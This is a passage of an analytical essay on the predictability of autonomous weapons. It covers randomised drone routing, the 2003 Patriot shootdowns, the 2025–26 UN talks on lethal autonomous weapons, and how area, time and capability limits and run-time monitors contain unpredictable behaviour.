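Jamming can also make headquarters lose its place in the drone's sequence of numbers. If the drone draws a new number every time it meets an obstacle, headquarters has to know how many obstacles the drone has met, and it loses count once the radio link fails. Tying each number to a particular minute of the flight avoids this, but headquarters still can't send a new seed if it learns that the enemy has the old one.

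The crews of air-defence batteries along the drone's route need to know that it is coming, or they may shoot it down, but any of them could leak the plan. If the owner tells everybody and the enemy learns the route every night, the drone gets through only 33% of the time.

### Planning for two audiences

Friends without the seed have to infer the drone's purpose by watching it, just as the enemy does. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) studies how a machine can act so that its friends understand what it is doing and its enemies don't.

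In their set-up, an actor has one true goal among n candidates. A friend and an enemy both know the list of candidates but not which one is true. Each has a sensor model, a rule that gives the observation he receives for each action and the state it leads to. Several actions can look the same to him. In one test on a grid, the enemy could tell only whether a robot had moved vertically or horizontally, while the friend could tell north or east from south or west. After each observation, an observer keeps every state of the world that fits what he has seen so far. If the enemy ends with X goals still possible and the friend with C, the plan's score is

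GD = (X − C) / (n − 1)

The score, called the goal difference, is 1 if the enemy has ruled out no goals and the friend knows the goal, and 0 if both have the same number of possible goals left.

Suppose a truck must deliver two packages, and factories A and B have two packages each, so there are six possible pairs. The enemy can't tell any of the packages apart. The friend can use a barcode database to tell which factory a package came from, but can't tell apart two packages from the same factory. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs and the enemy with six, so the score is (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. If it loads both packages from A, the friend knows the pair and the enemy is left with six, so the score is (6 − 1)/5 = 1.

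The planner can also set limits in advance, requiring a plan to leave the enemy with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j. If all the goals are equally likely beforehand, the enemy then identifies the true goal with probability at most 1/k and the friend with probability at least 1/j.

The guarantee about the enemy holds only if he doesn't know how the planner chooses. An enemy who knew that the truck always picks the plan that is clearest to its friend would realise that both packages came from the same factory, which would leave two possible pairs instead of six. The guarantee about the friend applies only at the end of the plan, and a friend who works out the goal as the truck arrives has no time to help it.

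The method also requires the actor to know both sensor models, and the models have to differ. Kulkarni and colleagues note that if they are the same, there is nothing to balance. If friends and enemies watch a drone through identical cameras, it can't be clear to friends and obscure to enemies, so its owner has to give his friends something extra, such as the barcodes.

Keeping a drone's target ambiguous can lengthen its route. Suppose a drone has two possible targets 10 km apart, each 13 km from the launch site. Flying straight to one covers 13 km but soon reveals the target. If the drone instead flies 12 km to the point midway between the targets and then turns toward one, it covers 17 km, which is 31% more.

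Kulkarni and colleagues tested an ordinary planner that ignored the observers against two that took them into account. One was an exact method that finds the best possible score in a fixed number of steps. The other was a faster search that accepts any plan within set limits on k and j. The exact method scored highest, but it produced longer plans than the search and couldn't run on the three most complex sets of problems. On those, the search averaged scores of 0.24 to 0.36. With five candidate goals, the enemy therefore ended with only about 1 to 1.4 more possible goals than the friend.

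Deciding whether a suitable plan exists can take a very large amount of computation, even with one observer. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the problem's size.

### Behaviour that no seed determines

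The owner of a trained neural network can test a copy on any picture he has, but he doesn't have the pictures his drone will take over enemy territory. An enemy who captures a copy of the network can photograph his own vehicles from different angles, try different nets and paint, and note which ones hide the vehicles from the network. He may then predict the drone's behavior better than its owner does, much as the attackers who practised against a copy of KataGo found weaknesses that its developers had missed.

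However, an owner can sometimes predict an opaque weapon. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares such a weapon to a combat dog. No handler can read a dog's mind, but one who has trained with it for a long time can usually tell what it will do. Wood can recognise six kinds of sniffing in his own pet, Buddy, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and hopes to find it first, while a stranger sees only a dog sniffing. A handler who knew an opaque weapon this well could predict it while the enemy could not, so the second premise can fail.

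The comparison with dogs is limited because a captured drone may contain the same software as the whole fleet, whereas an enemy who captures one dog learns little about the others. A software update can also suddenly change a machine's behavior, and its handler then has to relearn it. Wood's argument covers only systems that do not learn in the field. He says such learning can create "much deeper types of unpredictability".

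Homeland Security Newswire explains that such learning undermines testing because certification shows that a system met set requirements under set conditions on one date, and a weapon that keeps updating itself may soon differ from the version that passed. Ten drones that learn separately become ten different weapons. The enemy controls some of what they learn from and may know what it has taught them before the owner can recover their data. The owner could forbid learning in flight, then retrain and retest the drones at base, but they would adapt more slowly. The article adds that the two cases reported from Ukraine in 2026 did not involve weapons adapting to battlefield data.

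Swarms, groups of machines that coordinate with one another, can be unpredictable even if every machine follows a simple, published rule. Suppose each drone heads for the nearest target that no neighbour has claimed. A gust pushes drone 3 slightly ahead of drone 4, so drone 3 claims the first target. Drone 4 then takes the one drone 5 would have taken, and the change spreads through the swarm. This is emergent behaviour, a pattern that arises from the machines' reactions to one another. Giving the owner a seed wouldn't make this behaviour predictable, because the gust comes from outside the program.

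*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) compares swarms with and without a central planner. A centralised swarm's behaviour is easier to plan in advance, but the swarm is vulnerable to the loss of its leader. A decentralised swarm has no single point of failure and resists jamming better because it depends less on radio links, but it is harder to predict. The alleged trade-off between predictability and military advantage is real here, although the advantage comes from resistance to jamming and not from unpredictability itself. When Verbruggen wrote, engineers had tested most swarms only in simulations or laboratories, so the size of the effect in combat was unknown.

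### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery sent an encrypted signal asking the aircraft to identify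 itself, but an equipment fault that the crew didn't know about kept the Tornado from replying. A second, unencrypted identification system might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought this might also explain the missing codes. A secret plan of friendly routes would have had to reach the same isolated crew. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

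After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile launched. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this precaution contributed to the next accident. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

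Neither inquiry nor Hawley attributes the shootdowns to a random choice or a learned model. The rule that surprised the battalion's officer was so simple that anyone who remembered the mode could have predicted the launch. Testers could have predicted the first kind of error too. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of tests had shown the system misclassifying what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews, who had learned to trust the system, were never taught about it in training.

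Patriot's error rate was high per engagement but low per friendly flight. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,000. With so many friendly aircraft and only nine enemy missiles to engage, even rare errors could account for a large share of the engagements. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to these conditions. It also blamed the encrypted identification system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, and weak links between the air-defence systems.

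Automation had military value. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. But the errors did not confuse the Iraqis, whose missiles could not have exploited a more predictable Patriot anyway. The errors also weakened the coalition's defences. After the second shootdown, according to Hawley, the US Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific authorisation, which often takes too long against a ballistic missile. No Patriot fired again in that campaign, and fortunately no more missiles came.

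The board recommended more operator control and safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A corridor lets the batteries below predict where pilots will fly, but if it never moves, an enemy can lie in wait there. Moving it on a secret schedule would address this, provided every pilot and battery received the schedule.

### When a commander cannot follow the plan

A machine can also puzzle its own side with its advice. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) consider a commander who has to carry out a machine's plan without understanding it. They compare him to William Sherman, a Union general in the American Civil War. In 1863 Sherman expected Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg to fail, but he followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair argue that the more creative a machine's strategy is, the harder it will be for people to understand at first, and that a commander who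 rejects every such plan may lose to an enemy who doesn't.

Unlike an owner who can't predict his drone, the commander has a written plan that tells him exactly where each of his units will go, and the enemy hasn't seen it. But he doesn't know why the plan should work, so he can't easily tell when it has stopped working. If a bridge collapses on the third day, a commander who understood the plan would know whether to go round or give up.

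Explanations generated by the machine may not help. Hill and Blair warn that they can be reassuring but unrelated to the machine's actual calculations, and that nobody will have time to check them in battle. Wood gives the example of an image classifier that marked the parts of a photograph it had relied on. The marks for "Siberian husky" were almost the same as those for "flute". He thinks explanations are mainly useful to designers and people investigating faults, while users need to know when a system is likely to fail.

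Hill and Blair therefore want commanders to base their trust on results. Sherman trusted Grant because he knew him, and artillery crews fire when two independent calculations agree, without discussing the mathematics. Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to several AI systems built by different teams. The plan goes to the commander if the systems agree, and people investigate if they don't.

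Patriot's history is a strong argument against trusting an autonomous system because of its good record. The US Army was proud of Patriot's performance against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, that pride turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, and the Army cut its crews' training and experience. He had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. The apparent success was little evidence of how Patriot would perform among many friendly aircraft, and it had made the crews less able to notice a mistake.

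An autonomous system's record in war is also likely to be short. A system that fails one time in twenty has a 21% chance of succeeding thirty times in a row, and few commanders will see thirty comparable campaigns.

Cross-checks would catch some errors, but only if the systems make different ones. If three systems each give bad advice 10% of the time, independently, all three will be wrong together only 0.1% of the time. But if 5% of situations fool all of them in the same way, perhaps because they were trained in the same simulator, requiring them to agree can't reduce the error rate below 5%. The attack on KataGo also beat other Go programs, which suggests that systems developed separately can still make the same mistakes.

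Agreement is also a poor test of originality. Other competent planners would probably not have produced a plan as surprising as Grant's, so a rule that requires consensus may filter out the plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to use. Deliberate randomness can also cause disagreement that looks like error. Two perfect planners who draw the drone's route separately, each choosing A with probability 4/11, will disagree on 2 × 4/11 × 7/11, or about 46%, of nights, although neither has made a mistake. For such decisions, the systems should compare their odds before making the draw.

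## What the law requires to be predictable

According to the third premise of the alleged trade-off, an owner can use a weapon lawfully only if he can predict what it will do. If prediction means foreseeing every turn the weapon makes, a commander breaks the law whenever he lets a drone choose its route at random. But if he has to foresee only whom and what the attack will harm, he can leave much of the drone's behaviour to chance.

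### Three rules about the future

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, has three main rules for attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Most states have accepted them in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, but the basic rules also bind states as customary law.

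Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, such as tanks or ammunition depots. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A commander who launches a drone at noon therefore needs good reason to expect that whatever it hits at 12.40 will be a lawful target.

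The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, and lawyers judge them by what the commander could reasonably have known at the time. The number of civilians a strike actually kills therefore does not determine whether it was lawful.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Choosing between two weapons means comparing what each would probably do. Calling off an attack is a particular problem with autonomous weapons. A pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside the target can turn away, but a commander who has lost contact with his drone can't, so he has to consider before launch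 whether civilians might come near the target.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the ICRC's warning that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with these rules because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. The rules give no figure for how likely a mistake may be, or for how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a given radar station.

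### Behaviour and effects

All three rules concern what an attack does to people and objects, which can be very different from what the weapon itself does. Two hypothetical drones illustrate the difference.

The radar drone picks its route at random each night, but its owner has fixed the target (a radar station on a hill), the area it may cross and the size of its warhead. The road drone flies the same way every night, along ten kilometres of road, and its software selects which vehicle to attack. Although an observer on the ground could predict the road drone's movements much better than the radar drone's, a lawyer advising the commander would have far more trouble with the road drone.

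The radar drone's commander can settle the question of distinction before launch. He can also estimate the blast and the number of people near the radar, and that estimate depends little on the drone's route. The route matters legally only if it changes who gets hurt, for example because the drone may come down on the way. Suppose route A from the earlier two-route example crosses a village. If both sides use their best odds, the drone flies route A on 4/11 of nights and the interceptor stops it on 42% of those, so it comes down somewhere along route A on about 15% of nights. The commander has to include the likely harm to the village in his estimate.

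He could spare the village by always flying B, but that would lower the drone's guaranteed chance of getting through from 58% to 40%. The law doesn't specify how much of that chance he must give up, because what is feasible depends partly on military considerations. But it would be strange if he could make an unlawful flight lawful by picking it at random. Every route in the draw should therefore be one he could lawfully have chosen himself.

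Suppose the road drone's software attacks 90% of the military vehicles it passes and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military vehicles. On Monday the road carries 45 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones. With enough ammunition, the drone would attack an average of 40.5 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones, so about one attack in 400 would hit a civilian vehicle. By Tuesday the army has retreated, and the road carries 5 military vehicles and 95 civilian ones. The averages are now 4.5 and 1.9, so about 30% of attacks would hit civilian vehicles, even though the software performs as it did in its tests and the drone is still on time.

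An unpredictable choice of target isn't always a problem, either. If the same software searched a remote military airfield with twelve bombers and no civilians, the commander wouldn't know which bomber it would destroy, but he could still assess the attack.

So the law requires a commander to foresee a weapon's effects. But the commander of the road drone could do this only because he knew the 90% and 2% figures, which describe its behaviour. With an opaque system in unfamiliar terrain, he might not know either figure. When a weapon chooses its own targets, its owner has to know what mistakes it makes, how often, and under what conditions, even if he doesn't need to know which vehicle it will pick.

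### The draft of December 2025

States have been using a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. The group met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, records provisional agreement, with no part to be final until the whole text was agreed.

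The draft covers weapons that choose their own targets, such as the road drone. It does not cover the radar drone, because a person has chosen its target, but ordinary IHL still applies to that drone. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, the chair later made a similar distinction between a particular enemy formation that the attackers have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses.

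Two of the draft's prohibitions concern foresight. One bans inherently indiscriminate weapons in all circumstances. The other bans using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the particular circumstances. Under this second prohibition, using the same drone can be lawful over an airfield and unlawful over a road on a given day. The effects must be both anticipated and limited, so a commander who knows that a fire will spread from a depot into a town, and can't stop it, doesn't meet the requirement.

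The draft then lists measures that states "should" take, a weaker word than "must". Under these measures, people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, partly through four kinds of limits, which the table applies to the road drone.

| Limit | Possible setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Tanks and rocket launchers only | Attacks on lorries, which civilians also drive |
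| Duration | 30 minutes | Attacks after the traffic has changed |
| Area | A stretch of road without houses | Harm to people living beside the road |
| Number of engagements | One | Repeated attacks based on the same mistake |

With Monday's traffic, one attack has about a 0.25% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If the drone could attack 40 times and its errors were independent, the chance of hitting at least one would be about 9%. Limiting the number of attacks therefore makes the worst outcome much easier to foresee, even with the same software.

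These limits are of little use if the weapon can change them. Under the draft, states should ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants in an online consultation in January objected to the word "significantly". The word leaves a gap, since a drone that extends its search by five minutes at a time might never make a change that anyone would call significant.

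Choosing a route at random probably doesn't break the rule on mission parameters. If the commander has authorised eight routes, a drone that draws one of them has changed nothing he decided. It would be different if the drone invented a ninth. Türkiye took a similar view in September, when its delegate stated for the record that the rule does not preclude autonomous functions, including navigation, within parameters that a human has authorised. That is one government's interpretation, but no other delegation spoke against it before the session ended.

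The December draft also called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects. It mentioned anticipated effects several times but never used the word "predictable". According to Acheson, some participants in the consultation wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that nobody can adequately understand a system's effects without those properties.

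### From the July draft to the final report

The words returned in the draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft's two key provisions. Paragraph 32 kept the ban on use where the effects cannot be anticipated and limited. Paragraph 39(c) concerned the weapon's behaviour, requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in its operation and functioning. In the ICRC's view, the two provisions together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

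Delegates argued about paragraph 39(c) for most of the final session (31 August to 4 September). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial speech-recognition transcript, covers the debate of 2 September. The British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. Traceability, for instance, usually means the ability to reconstruct the data and reasoning behind a system's output, not the ability to trace a weapon back to the person responsible. Australia thought a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its functioning and effects within the law, and proposed adding a word such as "adequately".

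The chair's revision of 3 September dropped explainability and added "adequately" before "reliable" but not before "predictable". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph and Israel supported deletion, though the United States was willing to work on the concepts. Türkiye wanted a qualifier for predictability as well. Its delegate said absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that no complex system, "human operator or otherwise", could guarantee it.

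Pakistan's delegate agreed that absolute predictability was unachievable, but said that a system must be predictable for its users to anticipate its behaviour and effects. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with IHL, for instance in assessing collateral damage, if it could not predict the system's effects. A commander can meet both concerns without knowing every action the system will take. With the radar drone, the commander can assess the collateral damage without knowing the drone's route. Both concerns are much harder to answer for the road drone, because its error rates are the only basis for such an assessment.

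Paragraph 32 was also in dispute. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used", which it called a change of style, and to add a passage on risks that the group had agreed in 2019. The United States had technical objections and said that paragraphs 32 and 33 overlapped with others. The chair set both paragraphs aside for later.

Delegates settled the remaining points largely in informal meetings and adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. A few hours earlier, Türkiye had listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that used "must", which suggests that at least part of the prohibitions now used Russia's wording. The provision on legal reviews had moved from paragraph 38 to 37, so the chair had by then removed an earlier paragraph or merged it with another.

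The following week, In den Bosch summarised the result for states preparing the convention's next review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, and a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". A requirement to foresee effects therefore remained in some form. His summary doesn't mention predictability, and it is too general to show whether that word or the exact ban in paragraph 32 remained. Both can be checked in the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the meeting's documents. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

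### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its 2021 position defines them as weapons designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Because the definition concerns effects, it does not cover every weapon that acts unpredictably. It would not cover the radar drone or the road drone's software when used over the military airfield, but it would probably cover the same software on an unfamiliar road where nobody had counted the traffic.

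The definition adds to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, though critics could object that it only repeats it. It covers a weapon's design as well as its use, and it requires that people can explain the weapon's effects as well as predict them. Designers would therefore have to consider these requirements years before any commander did. But the definition leaves open the hardest question, which is what counts as "sufficiently", so two governments could apply it to the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

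The ICRC's working paper proposes two further rules that would make effects easier to foresee. One would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or intended purpose. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A commander who put buses on the target list would have to predict how each one was being used when the drone found it, which is unnecessary for tanks because they are military by nature.

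The other rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. It points to civilians and to wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers, whom it is illegal to attack. A soldier can surrender in a second by raising his hands, so an identification that was correct at launch may be out of date when the weapon fires. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons, a concern that would remain even if the weapons were perfectly predictable.

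### The case for relying on existing law

Russia stated the opposing view most plainly, at the September meeting to prepare for the review conference. Its delegate said that IHL applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. He added that such weapons have advantages that can reduce harm, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

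The American delegates in Geneva were comfortable with most of the concepts in the report's section on testing, training and bias, but wanted a clear statement that such measures serve compliance with IHL. When Russia proposed going back to earlier language on risks, they asked what had been insufficient about it. In March the United States had rejected the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The difference matters for predictability, since a commander may judge in good faith that his drone will find only tanks and be wrong because nobody has tested it in that terrain.

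A serious argument against a strict rule on predictability is that commanders have always sent out soldiers and pilots whose exact actions they couldn't foresee, and the law has never required them to foresee those actions. If a drone makes fewer mistakes than a pilot, such a rule could ground the drone and leave civilians worse off. Israel raised a related objection to paragraph 39(c). Its delegate said it was unclear what precise standards the terms set or how they related to compliance with IHL.

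But a pilot differs from a drone in law as well as in skill. The December draft states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and nobody in these debates seems to dispute this. A pilot who sees a school bus has a duty of his own to hold fire. If a drone replaces him, that duty doesn't pass to the drone, and the commander has to make the judgement earlier and with less information. A commander therefore needs to foresee more about a drone than about a pilot, even if the drone makes fewer mistakes. Existing law implies this but doesn't specify how much more. Austria's delegate warned that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

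### Directive 3000.09

One national approach is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement when deciding where and when to release the weapon. The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way.

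Its technical requirements come close to demanding predictable behaviour. Developers have to show through realistic tests that a system functions as anticipated, including against adaptive enemies who use practicable countermeasures. The system has to complete its attacks within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Operators need an interface they can readily understand, and any use of artificial intelligence has to follow the department's ethical principles, which include traceability and reliability.

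So the Pentagon had already adopted as policy much of what American delegates resisted in Geneva. This suggests they objected less to foresight than to an international standard that others could use to judge American weapons. A policy is also easier to relax than a treaty. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The policy also exempts from review some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Patriot's automatic mode.

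### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. A News quotes the ICRC describing it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions don't bind states, and even a large majority in the General Assembly can't impose a protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus.

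The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press, citing Reuters, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference settled on "develop" in the mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

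The result is a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, with a binding protocol as one possibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban unpredictable weapons. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

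The conference's president said the talks would clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which ones states can regulate instead. Whether IHL prohibits a weapon like the road drone may depend on the traffic. Delegates will therefore have to decide whether to write rules for types of weapon, as the convention's protocol on blinding lasers does, or for the conditions in which commanders may use them.

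## How limits on actions and capabilities contain unpredictability

Bounding limits what a system can or may do, so that its unpredictable choices all fall within a known set. If every action in the set is acceptable, the system's own side doesn't need to predict which one it will take. For example, a commander who has checked and approved eight routes for a drone doesn't have to know which one it will fly.

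Suppose action i would cause harm hᵢ and the system takes it with probability pᵢ. Then

Σ pᵢhᵢ ≤ max hᵢ

The average harm can't exceed the harm from the worst permitted action, whatever the probabilities are. An owner who has checked the worst action therefore knows an upper limit on the harm, even without knowing the odds. This is most useful for opaque learned behaviour and for swarms, because the owner can't use a seed to predict what they will do.

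The owner still has to predict what each permitted action would cause, and he has to be confident that the system will take only those actions.

### Limits on capability and limits on action

A capability limit removes the means of doing something, while an action limit forbids the system from using means it still has. An unarmed drone can't shoot anyone, but an armed drone ordered not to shoot still can if the software enforcing that order fails.

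| Limit | Kind | What enforces it | After a software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon aboard | Capability | There is nothing to fire | Holds, but the drone can still crash into something |
| Small warhead | Capability | The size of the charge | Holds |
| Short range | Capability | The size of the fuel tank | Holds |
| One missile | Capability | The drone carries no others | Holds |
| Stay inside an area | Action | Software compares the drone's position with a map | May fail |
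| Stop after 20 minutes | Action | A clock in the software | May fail |
| Attack only tanks | Action | Recognition software | May fail |
| Fire one missile out of six | Action | A counter in the software | May fail, with up to six shots |

Designers can sometimes replace an action limit with a capability limit. They can load one missile instead of six, or fit a timer that cuts the engine independently of the main computer.

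Capability limits are usually cruder than limits on actions. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), it could fly out up to 70 miles and then search an area of 62 square miles. If the software that kept it inside this area had failed, its fuel supply would have confined it only to a circle of about 15,400 square miles, nearly 250 times as large.

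### Probability and consequence

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides the risk of an autonomous system into the probability that its operator loses control of it and the consequences of losing control. Loss of control here means that the system no longer does what the operator intended. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm the system could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

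He compares two weapons that home in on radar. An operator fires the American HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM would hit a friendly radar only if one was in its narrow field of view during its short flight. The Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find one. Either weapon can destroy only one radar, but a reusable drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

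A weapon that fails less often can do more harm when it fails. Suppose weapon A carries one missile and fires it at a wrong target on one mission in 100, while weapon B carries six and fires them all at wrong targets on one mission in 1,000. A averages 0.01 wrong strikes per mission and B averages 0.006, so B is safer on average, but its worst mission is six times as bad. This difference is larger for a fleet. If 200 copies of B share a fault and the same conditions trigger it in all of them, they make 1,200 wrong strikes. Scharre points out that identical machines may well make precisely the same mistake at once, which thousands of people are very unlikely to do.

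Limits on an autonomous system's actions and capabilities mostly reduce the consequences of failure, whereas testing and better software mostly reduce its probability. Such limits help when nobody can state that probability with confidence.

Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon always has a higher damage potential than an equivalent weapon whose operator approves each target, because the operator can stop after the first mistake. But the autonomous weapon doesn't necessarily do more harm overall. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of the misidentifications. An autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes but can't be stopped might do less harm in most years, but far more in a year when it fails badly.

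### Limits on area and time

According to Work, the United States has restricted its autonomous weapons both to particular classes of target and to particular places or search times. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored to the seabed and released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Nobody could predict which submarine it would sink or when, but the Navy would have accepted almost any target the mine could attack.

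LOCAAS had to search on land, where the set of possible targets was much harder to check. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because the risk of hitting the wrong target grew with the search area and the length of the mission. If the chance of a wrong attack is 1 in 1,000 per square mile, the risk is about 1% over 10 square miles and about 6% over all 62. A radio link would have let an operator check targets, but Work says it would have raised the cost and introduced new vulnerabilities.

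A drone can keep to a permitted area as follows:

1. The commander draws the boundary and loads it before launch.
2. In flight, the drone estimates its position from satellite signals, motion sensors or images of the ground.
3. The software works out whether the drone could still turn back before the boundary if it carried on for another moment.
4. If it couldn't, the drone turns away, circles at a holding point or ends its flight somewhere the commander chose.

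A drone confined to a permitted area has to start turning before it reaches the boundary. If it flies at 40 metres per second, needs five seconds to turn away and may be wrong about its position by up to 100 metres, it should start turning 300 metres from the boundary. In a square area 2 km on each side, that leaves a square 1.4 km on each side, or about half the permitted ground, for normal flight. The safety margin therefore gives the drone fewer ways to surprise the enemy.

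### A monitor and a backup plan

Step 3 is a simple case of run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler monitor overrides a complex controller when the system is about to leave a safe set of states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a near-accident. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

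Auto GCAS only had to determine where the aircraft was, where it was heading and whether it could still pull up in time, not why the pilot had stopped flying. The same method works if the main controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

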